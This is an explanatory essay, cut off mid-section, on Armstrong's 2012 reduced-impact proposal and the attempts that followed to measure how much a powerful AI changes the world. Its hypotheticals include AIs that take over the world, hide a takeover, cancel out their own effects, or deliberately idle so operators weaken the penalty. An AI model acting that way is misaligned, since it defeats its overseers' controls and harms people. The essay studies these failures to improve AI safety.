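# Stuart Armstrong's "The mathematics of reduced impact" and the attempt to define low-impact AI

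## The 2012 proposal: compare the world with one where the AI never ran

Reduced impact, also called low impact, is an attempt to make a powerful AI safe by having it leave most of the world alone. The designers give the AI an ordinary task and subtract from its score a penalty that grows the more it changes the world. A rule for quantifying that change is called an impact measure. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early attempt at one in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), a post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long been interested in AI risk.

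The approach responds to the problem that goals that seem harmless can be dangerous when a very powerful AI pursues them. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives three examples: making paperclips, filtering the spam in an email account, and curing someone's cancer. A weak AI would probably pursue these as its owners intended. A very powerful one could seize the resources of the Earth and then the other planets to make far more paperclips, shut down the internet to stop the spam, or destroy every cell in the patient's body to remove the cancer. The standard remedy is to add conditions to the goal, starting with a ban on killing people. But a more powerful AI has more ways to reach the goal, so the list has to keep growing to forbid imprisoning people or reducing their happiness or free will, and nobody knows how to complete it. Low impact is an attempt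 to avoid needing such a list. Taylor et al. (2016) describe the same wish as getting a disease cured "without doing anything drastic", and warn that naive attempts to formalise it usually reward unintended behaviour.

Armstrong had already ruled out what looked like the simplest fix, building a satisficer. A satisficer stops looking for more expected utility (its score averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) once it reaches a target, while a maximiser always looks for more. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argued that a self-improving satisficer could very easily hit its target by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser's expected utility is never lower than that of a satisficer with the same utility function, and nothing in the satisficer's goal counts against the switch. One commenter objected that a sensible satisficer would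 have the cutoff inside its utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. Armstrong replied that this is just a maximiser with a bounded utility function.

Bounded maximisers also go wrong. An AI whose goal is to have nine paperclips is never quite certain that it has nine, and it can always become slightly more certain by recounting them with better equipment. A bound therefore makes the gain from taking over the world tiny but doesn't eliminate it, so something else has to outweigh the remaining gain.

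### From an intuition to two forecasts

Armstrong's candidate for that counterweight came from thinking about prediction. Someone playing chess against the computer Deep Blue can't foresee the moves but can foresee losing. Likewise, the most important fact about a future with a superintelligent AI is what the AI wants. If it wants to tile the universe with smiley faces, the name of the next US president hardly matters. Conversely, Armstrong reasoned, if an AI has reduced impact, its motivation is not especially important, and a world without the AI would look much like the world with it. So perhaps one can measure impact by how much the AI's existence changes a forecast of the future.

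Penalizing an AI for changing the forecast only helps if an AI that barely changes it, by the chosen measure, can't be doing anything terrible. Most objections to the proposal dispute this assumption. The converse, that a low-impact AI would barely change the forecast, is plausible but not enough to make the penalty work.

Armstrong wrote the post, whose full title ends with "help needed", mainly to ask readers whether they knew of mathematical or computational tools that could make the idea rigorous. He took the method for defining a world without the AI from his work on utility indifference two years earlier. One of his ways of comparing worlds, by a huge list of measurements, resembled a proxy for human survival that he, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had used in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), their paper on Oracle AIs, which act only by answering questions. Bostrom calls the general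 aim "domesticity", as Armstrong noted in a follow-up post, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013). Armstrong saw reduced impact as an interim stage that would allow time to correct errors and perhaps to work up to an AI that shares human values.

The setup has two AIs, a master and a disciple. The master is superintelligent but can only write the disciple's source code, S. The disciple acts in the world. The master sends S to the disciple along a wire, where a chance event X takes place. If X=1, the code arrives intact and the disciple runs. If X=0, the event erases the code and there is no disciple. The designers make X=1 very likely because they want the disciple to run.

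Before choosing a piece of code S, the master uses all its evidence, e, to make two forecasts, each a probability distribution over future worlds. P(e,S,1) is the forecast if it writes S and the code gets through, and P(e,S,0) is the forecast if it writes S and the code is lost (X=0). Armstrong assumes the X=0 future is safe, so the distance between the two forecasts is the impact of choosing S. The master looks for code that does the task well while keeping that distance small. Most of the post is about the hard part, which is how to define a distance between the two distributions.

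Armstrong made the disciple a paperclip-maker whose utility rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and is flat after that. It moves freely around an open factory with no other precautions, so only its own design keeps it from leaving. If the scheme works, the master will recognize that a disciple that makes its paperclips and stops is a better design than one that conquers the planet to make sure it has made a thousand.

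### Why a chance event

In the 2013 post, Armstrong called it "asking for trouble" to have the AI compare the actual world with one in which nobody had ever built it. A running AI has a great deal of evidence that it is running, so somebody would have to specify which of those facts it should pretend are false and what else would then have been different. A commenter suggested that the AI simply model a world with a resistor in its place. Armstrong liked the idea but thought it much harder to specify than the outcome of a future random event.

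X hasn't happened yet when the master makes its forecasts, so both outcomes are possible and the two futures share a single history up to that moment. Ordinary conditional probability is therefore enough, and the AI doesn't have to assume anything false. The master, the factory and the people who built them exist in both futures, so the comparison measures only what the disciple adds.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) uses the same device for a different purpose. Armstrong imagined explosives wired to an AI and adjusted the AI's utility function so that it valued X=1 and X=0 equally and had no reason to interfere with the detonator. The paper recommends something like a quantum measurement for X, partly so that X's probability stays fixed whatever the AI learns. If the AI could rule out X=0 in advance, the adjustment would also involve dividing zero by zero.

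Randomness matters for reduced impact as well. In reply to a comment on the 2012 post, Armstrong gave the example of an X that depends on a politician who has promised to choose X=1. The AI might then treat X=0 as evidence that the politician has a brain tumour, so the two forecasts would differ for reasons unrelated to the disciple. A random X only partly addresses the commenter's worry about blackmail by anyone who knows its value, since somebody could break in afterwards and look. Armstrong granted that the AI also needs a good enough picture of the world to find X in it, but he thought this a simpler problem than the ones other counterfactuals raise.

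The 2013 post gave failure even odds, which is fine for a thought experiment but wasteful in practice. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is, so the comparison still makes sense when the AI is almost certain to run. They also drop the two-AI arrangement. In their version, the signal that switches the AI on travels along the wire and passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the signal getting through, and not-X is the world in which the AI stays off. But the chance of blocking shouldn't be too small. Commenting on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can produce strange beliefs, such as sceptical hypotheses. For example, an AI that has to assume a one-in-a-trillion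 failure may find it more plausible that the world is not what it seems.

People could have a similar problem. Armstrong's later post *Humans get different counterfactuals* describes two ways they might spoil the not-X world. They might decide that, since something so unlikely has happened, all their models must be wrong, and start behaving erratically. Or they might be embarrassed and turn the AI on again. If the operators always retry, the AI still runs in the not-X world, only a few minutes later, and a takeover might look like a small change from a baseline that already contains one. Part of Armstrong's answer is to make it very likely that people don't immediately try again.

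The 2012 post assumes away a larger difficulty. News of the first successful reduced-impact AI would alter later research whatever the disciple did in its factory. Armstrong asked readers to ignore this long-term social effect for the time being, though he admitted it was "not clear at all" how to do so in practice. One suggestion was to commit to a million separate experiments, so that no single run mattered much, and another was to hide the disciple in a box. Armstrong and Levinstein keep the box, which has the unusual purpose of stopping people from seeing whether the AI is on, so that the X and not-X worlds don't diverge merely because somebody noticed.

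### Weighing the task against the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's overall objective as

U = u − μR

where u is the utility function for the task, R is the penalty function, and μ is a positive number, the penalty weight, that sets how much impact counts against success.

They require u to have an upper bound, and want a score near that bound to be fairly easy to get. R needs no bound. Suppose that u runs from 0 to 1 and that doing nothing scores zero on both u and R. The AI can always do nothing, so it will never pick a plan with U below zero. For any plan it does pick, μR is at most u, which is at most 1, so R is at most 1/μ. Christiano made essentially this point in the comments on the 2012 post. If u had no upper bound, this guarantee would fail, because a plan could offset a huge penalty with an even larger number of paperclips. The task should be easy for a separate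 reason. Armstrong argued in the same comments that if a modest plan already gets nearly all the available utility, takeover can add very little, so even a small difference in the penalty outweighs the gain.

The 2013 post sorts the master's options into three kinds: a disciple that does nothing, one that makes a paperclip or two and little else, and one that optimises the universe. In an illustration with invented numbers, the second kind scores slightly below perfect because something might go wrong in the factory.

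| Plan | u | R | U if μ = 0.01 | U if μ = 1 | U if μ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.9795 | 0.93 | −0.52 |
| Takeover | 1 | 0.90 | 0.991 | 0.10 | −26 |

With μ at 0.01, the penalty is too weak and takeover scores highest. At 30, it is so strong that the AI does nothing. The modest plan beats takeover when 0.98 − 0.05μ is greater than 1 − 0.90μ, which is when μ is above about 0.024, and it beats doing nothing when μ is below 19.6. This range is wide enough that an engineer who started with a very large μ and halved it until the AI did something useful would almost certainly land in it.

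Now suppose that people notice the paperclips and write about them, other laboratories change their plans, and the modest plan's R rises to 0.88. The window of safe μ values shrinks to between 1 and about 1.11, and lowering μ from 1.2 to 0.96 would skip this window, taking the AI from idleness to a takeover. If R rises to 0.89, no value of μ is safe, because the modest plan needs μ above 2 to beat takeover and below about 1.10 to beat doing nothing. In general, there is a safe setting only if the modest plan has less impact per unit of task utility than takeover does.

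Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range of μ that allows safe, useful action may be easy to miss or may not exist. They write that the obvious way to calibrate the penalty is to start with a large μ and gradually reduce it, but that a million steps could conceivably produce no action and the next one a dangerous action. They consider the absence of a safe range the more basic problem. The mere fact that the AI had acted might be reported and discussed until it affected AI development, economic policy and even philosophy, and an AI able to predict this would have to count it as impact.

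In the 2013 post, Armstrong took some comfort from the idea that an AI cleverer than its designers expected would foresee more of its own effects, face a larger R, and so be more likely to do nothing. But he added that an AI might deliberately do nothing to get people to set the penalty too low. This could work because an idle AI tempts its owners to reduce μ. Armstrong and Levinstein instead looked for ways to exempt particular wanted effects from the penalty.

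## Four ways to measure the difference between two futures

An impact penalty needs a baseline and a measure of how far the AI departs from it. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues treat these as separate choices in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). Armstrong used the chance event X to set the baseline, but for the measure he had only four rough intuitions, some without a formula.

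The obvious measure adds up |P(e,S,1)(w) − P(e,S,0)(w)| over every possible world w, where each world is specified down to the last detail. But a world that contains the running disciple has practically no chance of occurring when X=0, and a world without it has practically no chance when X=1. The two forecasts therefore don't overlap, and the sum is always 2, its maximum, whether the disciple makes one paperclip or conquers the planet.

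The usual tool for comparing probability distributions, Kullback–Leibler divergence, fails for the same reason. The divergence of P from Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w)/Q(w)]

which is roughly how much extra surprise awaits someone who expects Q when the truth is P. If P gives any probability to a world that Q rules out, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that this always happens here, because X is certain in one distribution and impossible in the other.

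A penalty that is the same for every action has no effect on which action the AI picks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, warns in *Low impact* (2016) that designers might not notice this in time. A weak AI with a crude model of the world might think that most of its actions affect only a few things, so the penalty would seem to work. Once it learned enough physics to realise that every action slightly disturbs everything in its future, all its options would carry the maximum penalty. It would then behave as if there were no penalty, and by that point it might be too clever to shut down.

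### Grouping worlds by a long list of variables

Armstrong's first intuition was that "similar worlds should be similarly likely" whether or not anyone builds the disciple. This requires coarse graining, or treating worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables. *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggests a huge list, including the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city, ticket prices for travelling circuses and the quantity of pesticide used on strawberries. Worlds with very similar results form a group W, and the measure adds up |P(e,S,1)(W) − P(e,S,0)(W)| over the groups. The two probability distributions can overlap, because the same GDP and circus prices are possible with or without a disciple.

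Armstrong called this method "twenty (million) questions", and he and Levinstein later raised the number to twenty billion. Their list includes the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. They write V for the full set of values in a world and propose the penalty

R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|not-X)|

where the maximum is over all possible sets of values. The number of these sets grows exponentially with the number of variables and soon exceeds the number of particles in the reachable universe. Since the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once, Armstrong and Levinstein expect loopholes to become much harder to find as the list grows.

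The variables mustn't be too closely tied to X. The AI's own electricity consumption would reveal whether it was on, but the consumption of the whole county might be fine. The variables don't have to be well defined. The closing prices in Shanghai could be whatever signal comes down a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but the signal would still help to sort worlds into groups. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an AI in control of the world could set the variables to any values it liked, but the list is supposed to prevent it from gaining that control.

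Taking the maximum works badly with a long list of variables. Suppose there are ten independent variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 if the AI is off. They have 1,024 possible combinations, or cells, each with probability 1/1024. If the AI forces one variable to be 1, half the cells double in probability and the other half drop to zero, so no cell changes by more than 1/1024. If it forces all ten, one cell becomes certain and R is 1023/1024. The table compares this with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of all the changes.

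| Variables the AI fixes | Largest change in any cell | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.969 |
| 9 | 0.499 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The maximum is large when the AI determines the future almost completely, but tiny when the AI changes the probabilities and leaves them spread over many possible futures. This problem gets worse as the number of variables grows. If the list had a billion variables, an AI could fix all but a hundred and R would still be less than one in 10^30. An AI that conquered the Earth but left the weather to chance might receive almost no penalty.

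This is the opposite of what Armstrong had asked for in the comments on the 2012 post. He wanted a discrepancy in one variable to count as much as a discrepancy in all of them, and joked about a guard who says that no camera shows an intruder except camera 5, which must be broken. Total variation distance comes closer to what he wanted, since fixing a single variable raises it to 0.5, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could work. But long lists are a problem for this measure too. If the AI nudged each of ten million independent variables from a 50% chance to 50.1%, the distance would be about 0.998, nearly the same as for a takeover. Comparing the variables one at a time and taking the largest shift would give 0.5 for a fixed variable and 0.001 for the nudges. This seems better than either measure, though it would give zero for an AI that changed only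 the correlations between variables.

### Objections to the list

Yudkowsky objects that deciding which variables matter requires human values, which low impact was meant to avoid specifying. Armstrong hoped that if the list of variables was long and varied enough, nobody would have to know which ones were important. His main worry was that there might not be enough suitable variables to cover every kind of misbehaviour. He also saw that the grouping could lump together worlds that people would find very different, or separate worlds they would consider virtually identical. Krakovna told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both independent of values and useful, a point she credited to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. One of her examples was Armstrong's bucket of water, where judging the side effect requires knowing something about what people want.

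Other critics pointed out that a program's variable for the iron in the Earth's atmosphere would depend on sensors, and that the AI could tamper with those sensors or with its own beliefs about them. One commenter argued that anyone who could make an AI care about the iron itself, rather than a sensor reading, would have done much of the work needed to make it care about human preferences.

Armstrong disagreed. He thought he could probably define iron in terms of basic physics within a few weeks, and that "Earth's atmosphere" would only require a sensible definition of position as well. Defining love is much harder. The definition of iron could be slightly wrong, provided it still picked out something in the atmosphere that a badly behaved AI would disturb. He conceded that the method would probably fail if the AI lacked a decent model of the world. This seems right, but it means that coarse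 graining depends on solving another open problem, which is how to tie an AI's goals to things outside its sensors.

Another commenter invoked Goodhart's law, the tendency of a useful metric to stop working, or to do harm, when someone optimises it too hard. (*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens.) The commenter compared the penalty to a wish that the AI grants to the letter. Armstrong answered that the master would check the disciple's likely behaviour, but the commenter replied that this would show only whether the disciple followed the rules, not whether the result was morally acceptable. Armstrong then suggested using more measurements than there are bits in the disciple's source code. He thought Goodhart's law arises mainly because the indicator is much simpler than the thing it stands for, which makes it easier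 to subvert the indicator than to improve the thing.

I don't think counting bits settles much.

A short program can act on millions of variables at once, and millions of measurements may share a weakness if they all reach the AI through the same few networks.

Armstrong also said he could find a loophole in any wish for immortality, but with a few million constraints across nature, industry and the internet he "wouldn't know where to begin". A commenter replied with the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's remark that one can make a design so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious deficiencies. Armstrong agreed but thought the absence of an obvious flaw had to count for something, especially as the AI could always do nothing. He suggested testing the idea on toy problems.

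The commenter proposed testing it on people. One group would build a network of constraints, and someone three standard deviations more intelligent would look for a loophole. The commenter guessed that each attempt would take a few days and have about a 1% chance of success, so this person would find one within a year. Armstrong said he didn't know. An AI would have an advantage over this person because it could make its failed attempts in its own planning, where nobody would see them.

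### Comparing the shape of the uncertainty

Armstrong's next idea needs no list. It is to check whether the two forecasts have "the same shape", regardless of what the worlds contain. The reasoning is that an ordinary future is uncertain in many ways, while a powerful AI with a goal would concentrate probability on futures that serve that goal. One could compare the two distributions' means and variances, their number of peaks, or the highest probability of any single world. Means and variances require a numerical scale for worlds, so Armstrong and Levinstein would like the distributions to look similar on a wide variety of natural scales.

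Armstrong also considered description length, the number of bits in the shortest complete description of something. For impact to be low, the two forecasts should take about equally long to describe, and anyone who has the forecast with the disciple should need very little extra information to work out the forecast without the disciple. But the shortest description of the forecast with the disciple might be the master's source code plus the statement that X=1, which would be short however much damage the disciple did. Armstrong tentatively suggested requiring much shorter descriptions, which would have to leave out some detail.

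All these comparisons share a weakness, which is that forecasts of very different futures can have the same shape. Suppose that without the AI, Alice and Bob are equally likely to win an election. The AI could instead replace humanity with one of two kinds of paperclip factory, chosen by a coin toss. Both forecasts have two equal peaks. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise the general problem, but say only that a sufficiently robust statistical description might avoid it.

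Armstrong and Levinstein also mention Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes Kullback–Leibler divergence and some that stay finite. The simplest finite one is the squared distance, Σ(P(w) − Q(w))². If P and Q have no worlds in common, this equals ΣP(w)² + ΣQ(w)², which depends only on how concentrated each distribution is. So on exact worlds it is another comparison of shape, and an AI could lower it by making the future more random. They leave open whether any bounded divergence would work.

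### How much it matters that the AI ran

In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong called a different approach the most promising. It requires that whether the AI ran (X) be fairly unimportant for predicting the future. The 2012 version compares the importance of X with that of the other evidence, e. One would measure a fact's importance by changing it slightly and seeing how far the forecast moves.

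It is hard to choose which facts to compare X with. After twenty trillion cat videos, one more adds almost nothing, so X would look important beside it. Armstrong considered compressing the evidence to remove the repetition, but then every remaining bit seems equally informative. The name of the next US president is intuitively more important than the species of a garden plant, but a different plant would disturb the particles around it differently, and within eight minutes even the atoms in the sun would be in different positions. Ranking the president's name higher requires coarse graining again, to ignore most of this detail.

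The 2013 post gives a simpler formula:

R(w) = |P(w_F|X=1) − P(w_F|X=0)|

Here w_F is the part of world w in a region F, such as everything from two hours after the experiment starts. The penalty adds this up over all worlds. The formula leaves out the time when the disciple is running, so worlds with different pasts can share a future. Armstrong relies on the AI's inability to predict chaotic events to blur the remaining differences.

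A commenter suspected that a discreet takeover would receive a smaller penalty than a blatant one. Armstrong replied that R depends only on how much the probabilities of two worlds change, not on how different the worlds are. An AI that can foresee its own secret takeover receives the full penalty. This is reassuring about secret takeovers, but it also means that an AI certain that someone will find one extra paperclip receives the same penalty as an AI certain that it will conquer the planet.

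Armstrong and Levinstein's version does take size into account. They choose a large set of utility functions, 𝒰, and a large set of facts that are compatible with both X and not-X. The penalty is

R = max |E(u′|A, X) − E(u′|A, not-X)|

where E is the expected value, u′ is any function in 𝒰, and A is any collection of those facts. In other words, R is the most that learning whether the AI ran could change anyone's expected utility, for any of the listed utility functions and whatever else they knew. The AI, or another superintelligence, could pick functions likely to include everything humans might care about. The designers would add others for safety and remove any that care directly about X. Nobody would have to work out which function is right.

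This looks like the best of the proposals, but it needs more rules. Multiplying a utility function by a thousand leaves the preferences it represents unchanged but makes its contribution to R a thousand times larger, so the functions need a common scale. The facts need restricting too. For example, the statement "either the AI ran and Alice won, or it didn't run and Bob won" is compatible with both X and not-X, but anyone who knows it can infer the winner from whether the AI ran. A utility function that depends on who wins would then produce a large penalty for an AI that did nothing. Attainable utility preservation, the measure Alexander Turner develops in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also uses a set of goals, but applies them to what the agent can achieve.

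Armstrong's last intuition in 2012 was that the disciple shouldn't change which current facts matter most. If nobody builds an AI in the next year, the name of the next president matters more than whether some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If an AI is about to take over, that weakness in human minds matters more, because everyone will be dead before the election. The penalty would be the distance between two lists of the importance of every known fact, one under X=1 and the other under X=0.

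Armstrong thought this potentially very powerful. To take over without incurring the penalty, an AI would have to use only facts that were going to be important anyway, and in the right proportions. But the method needs a numerical measure of importance, and he admitted he had no clear way to get one. Scoring each fact separately isn't enough, because facts interact. When two gases are about to mix, for example, a change in the pressure of one can cancel a change in the other. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the idea only briefly, as the option of checking how important other facts are once X is known.

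### Could anyone tell that the AI had run?

Armstrong added another measure in *Reduced impact AI* (2013). If investigators with the best possible computers search the world in fifty years and find no evidence about whether someone ever existed, that person probably had very little impact. Armstrong applied this test to the AI. The hypothetical investigator is an idealised version of the AI's own reasoning, with almost unlimited time and memory. It receives slightly noisy data, D, on the position and velocity of every particle in a slice of the future, such as everything fifty years from now. The noise is necessary because in a deterministic universe, perfect data would reveal the whole past.

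The ideal reasoner compares P(D|X) with P(D|not-X). If the ratio is near 1, the data provide almost no evidence about whether the AI ran. The real AI can't perform this calculation, so it estimates the ratio the ideal reasoner would find and uses that expected ratio as its penalty.

Yudkowsky recalls being alarmed when someone proposed an impact penalty written as a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero. An AI with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties. The 2013 ratio seems open to the same objection, since P(D|not-X) can be extremely small.

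An ideal reasoner with enough data might also always detect the AI, however little it did. In *Reduced impact in practice*, Armstrong (2014) described an alternative that he and Yudkowsky had developed, based on random samples of the future. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, the ideal reasoner receives a randomly chosen fraction ρ of the data, and R is the smallest ρ at which the expected ratio, in either direction, exceeds 10. A small sample is enough to expose an AI that has rebuilt the world, because it leaves traces everywhere, while an AI that has made a few paperclips might escape detection until the reasoner has nearly all the data.

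But this makes R small when the impact is large, whereas a penalty should increase with impact. Suppose the reasoner needs only 0.1% of the data to detect a takeover but 90% to detect a modest plan, with task scores of 1 and 0.98 and a penalty weight μ of 1. Subtracting R gives the takeover 0.999 and the modest plan 0.08, so the AI chooses the takeover. Replacing R with 1 − R reverses the order, giving the takeover 0.001 and the modest plan 0.88. The formula also needs a value for an AI that the reasoner never detects, and the natural choice is R = 1, which makes the corrected penalty zero.

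With the sign corrected, undetectability has the advantage that nobody has to choose variables or utility functions. But it misses harms that leave no trace. A commenter on the 2013 post pointed out that the AI could still simulate humans without restriction. If simulated people can suffer, an AI could cause a great deal of suffering inside its box, erase the evidence, and incur no penalty.

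## Butterfly effects, cover-ups and getting useful work done

All of these measures give an AI a reason to keep the future close to the one without it, and Yudkowsky thought this reason was itself dangerous. In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he predicted that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects (large changes that can grow from tiny disturbances) and force the world back onto its no-AI course. This is usually called offsetting. In his example, someone asks a question-answering AI whether a certain program ever halts, and it says yes. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

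Christiano also doubted that Armstrong's project would succeed, but he thought this objection failed because an AI that can always do nothing won't take an action whose penalty exceeds the value of the task. The designers therefore need a penalty that reliably exceeds that value for massive nanotechnology but leaves some useful action worth taking.

Yudkowsky answered that physics isn't stable enough for this. Even a transistor firing differently sends out disturbances that keep growing, so any departure from the "null action" would carry a huge penalty. The AI would therefore always take the null action, but it could still exploit whatever the definition of that action left open, such as the exact timing of its display or the radiation from its circuits.

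### Chaos and predictable consequences

Christiano replied that the penalty depends on what the AI believes, not on how its electrons eventually affect the weather. Armstrong had specified that the AI should make its two forecasts before subtracting one from the other, and this order matters. Suppose the AI is sure that running the disciple will move a hurricane but has no idea where. Its forecast for Florida is the same whether or not the disciple runs, so the difference is zero. If the AI instead estimated how much the two actual futures would differ, the answer would be large, because it knows that the hurricane will hit a different place.

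Christiano also argued that chaos keeps small causes from changing the probability of large events. He suggested thinking of the hurricane as the XOR, or parity, of a million events, which means it happens if an odd number of them happen. Flipping any one event then always changes whether there is a hurricane. But if even one of the others is a fair coin toss that the AI can't foresee, the probability of a hurricane is 50% whatever the AI does.

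The commenter wedrifid objected that the AI might have some information about every one of the other events, in which case flipping one would change the forecast. It would, but the change shrinks quickly as the number of events grows. Suppose the AI knows each of 20 other independent inputs with 90% confidence. The gap between the probabilities of each input's two values is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the gap for the parity of all 20 is the product of these gaps. Flipping the AI's own input therefore changes the hurricane's probability by 0.8^20, or about 0.012. With 100 other inputs, the change is about 2×10^-10. Even if the AI shifted the probabilities of ten million independent hurricanes by this much, the total variation distance between its two forecasts would be less than one in a million.

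Wedrifid also complained that this "background probability" exists only in the mind of someone who doesn't know what will happen. That is where it needs to exist for this penalty. Christiano added that the argument doesn't depend on quantum randomness. In a deterministic universe, one can appeal to Yao's XOR lemma, a result in complexity theory. Roughly, the lemma is that if a bit is somewhat hard for a limited computer to predict, the parity of many such bits is almost impossible for it to predict.

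Wedrifid then gave an example that involved neither weather nor chaos. Researchers ask the AI about a program whose halting would prove a theorem. The AI foresees that the theorem will lead to new applied physics, then to a new way of producing energy, and then to one of several outcomes that all count as large changes. Refusing to answer seems even worse, because it would show the researchers how significant the answer was, so the AI does something drastic. Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and said that in his own version, the answer would predictably cause a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI would then do everything in its power to reunite them.

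This defeats the appeal to chaos, since a single predictable consequence is enough to produce a penalty. But it doesn't show that the AI would do something drastic. In Armstrong's design, the baseline is a world where a chance event blanks out the AI's output. As another commenter pointed out, if the AI chooses to output nothing, the researchers see the same blank and react in the same way, provided they destroy all traces of its reasoning. Silence therefore incurs no penalty, so the AI in wedrifid's story would stay silent. Christiano was right that the AI has a safe option, but wedrifid's example shows that it would choose silence whenever an answer mattered.

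Offsetting remains a danger when it appears to add little penalty. Suppose an answer is worth 0.9 and its foreseeable effects carry a penalty of 2. Answering scores −1.1, so the AI stays silent. If it can cancel enough of the effects to reduce the penalty to 0.3, answering and offsetting together score 0.6, so it does both. Whether this is harmless depends on whether the impact measure registers the methods the AI uses to offset.

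Christiano described a narrower design that would allow useful answers. The AI sits in a well-insulated box, and a quantum measurement decides whether its actions have any effect. The penalty counts only differences between the two cases that appear outside the box within the next hour. After thirty minutes, the operators destroy everything in the box except a small memory register, and after an hour they read the answer in it. The answer may then change the world, but the penalty no longer applies, so the AI has no reason to prevent the change.

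Yudkowsky asked what the impact measure added, since it seemed to him that one could get the same safety by giving the AI a goal that ends after an hour, limiting its output to a few bits and blowing up the computer. Christiano replied that an AI with a one-hour goal might still break out and kill everyone within the hour to secure its reward, and the penalty would discourage this. The penalty adds a modest amount of safety. Christiano called the design a formalisation of "stay in the box" and said he was defending it only to show that butterfly effects weren't the problem. The AI could still choose a harmful answer, and he was very sceptical that anyone could prevent that.

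### Penalising the largest deviation at any moment

Armstrong addressed offsetting by making the penalty depend on the largest deviation at any moment. He didn't want an AI to seize the world with nanotechnology and then rearrange it to look untouched. Suppose an AI's takeover causes a deviation of 0.9 for one month and 0.01 for the rest of fifty years. Its average deviation is about 0.011, lower than that of a harmless plan with a constant deviation of 0.05. If the penalty is the maximum deviation instead, the takeover scores 0.9 and the harmless plan still scores 0.05.

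Armstrong also wanted to choose variables that are unpredictable after small disturbances but somewhat predictable after large ones. The level of the Dow Jones might be a poor choice if the company that built the AI is about to go public and publish its test results, because the AI could foresee the effect of its own success. The index's volatility might be better. If the AI could still predict its effect on one of the variables, it would do nothing.

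The maximum deviation could be high for every useful plan. A commenter observed that the world in a hundred million years will look very different simply because people used the AI for something. The commenter suggested giving later deviations less weight, by a factor such as e^−t, but this would favor plans that delay their effects. If t is in years, a takeover that starts in ten years would count for less than a twenty-thousandth of one that starts today.

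The maximum also doesn't help if the takeover never affects the measured variables. Armstrong accepted that his defence would fail against some kinds of "miracle science", and an AI that could keep every measured variable as it would have been without the AI, from the start, would incur no penalty.

The undetectability measure in *Reduced impact AI* was more exposed to offsetting because it examined only a brief period fifty years in the future. A commenter suggested that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that it would have to recreate the art and engineering of those years, make new people with false memories, use mirrors to catch the light that had already left the solar system, and then hide the mirrors. The commenter proposed a second check at sixty years, and Armstrong suggested examining the whole interval between the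 two checks. Examining the whole interval makes a cover-up harder for the same reason that taking the maximum does, but it still leaves the AI free before the interval begins.

### When success counts as impact

In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong tried to avoid the social effects of success by making the work useless. The disciple builds a paperclip in a box, and after an hour an antimatter bomb destroys the box and everything in it. A cloud of chaotic antimatter gas surrounds the box to scramble any remaining traces. Nobody watches the AI. Armstrong assumed it could easily get out if it had a reason to, so the bomb and gas aren't there to contain it.

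A commenter asked what would happen if somebody needed the paperclip. People build an AI because they expect its work to make a difference, so success would carry a large penalty and the AI would probably refuse to work. Or it might make the paperclip and then carefully take over the universe so that nobody found out about the paperclip or the takeover. The commenter called this a "cover-up AI".

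Armstrong answered, as before, that a secret takeover incurs the full penalty. Another commenter added that even if secrecy reduced the penalty somewhat, a takeover should still score far worse than one paperclip. These replies seem sufficient for a paperclip that nobody sees, but they are much weaker for useful work, because the AI's success may change the forecast about as much as a takeover would.

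In a more troubling example that Yudkowsky gave later, an AI cures cancer but has to minimise its other effects. Since the cure reduces deaths, the AI might kill enough people to bring the death rate back to its previous level. Similarly, an AI that paints every car pink might interfere with people's eyesight so that they don't notice. In both cases, the AI is penalised for the benefits people wanted from the task. Exempting every consequence of success from the penalty would permit too much, because the pink paint might consist of self-replicating machines, whose spread would also be exempt. People can easily distinguish the machines' spread from the change in what people see because they object only to the spread, but that judgement again relies on human values.

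He also worried that a badly chosen measure might be lowest for a strange outcome, such as a universe in which all matter is frozen. An AI that minimises change from the present would try to stop people from living and the weather from changing, whereas an AI that offsets its effects tries to reproduce a future in which both continue. Armstrong's baseline avoids the simplest version of this problem, because a frozen world would be very far from the no-AI forecast.

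### Three ways to let wanted effects through

Armstrong thought it was easier to say which good effects people wanted than to list all the bad ones, so he looked for ways to exempt the good ones. In *Reduced impact AI*, a comet is heading for Earth and governments have built a giant laser on the moon, but they don't know exactly where to aim it. The AI sends the coordinates through an output channel, a designated message O whose effects are exempt from the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein adapt their list-of-variables measure to this by putting the same message into both forecasts:

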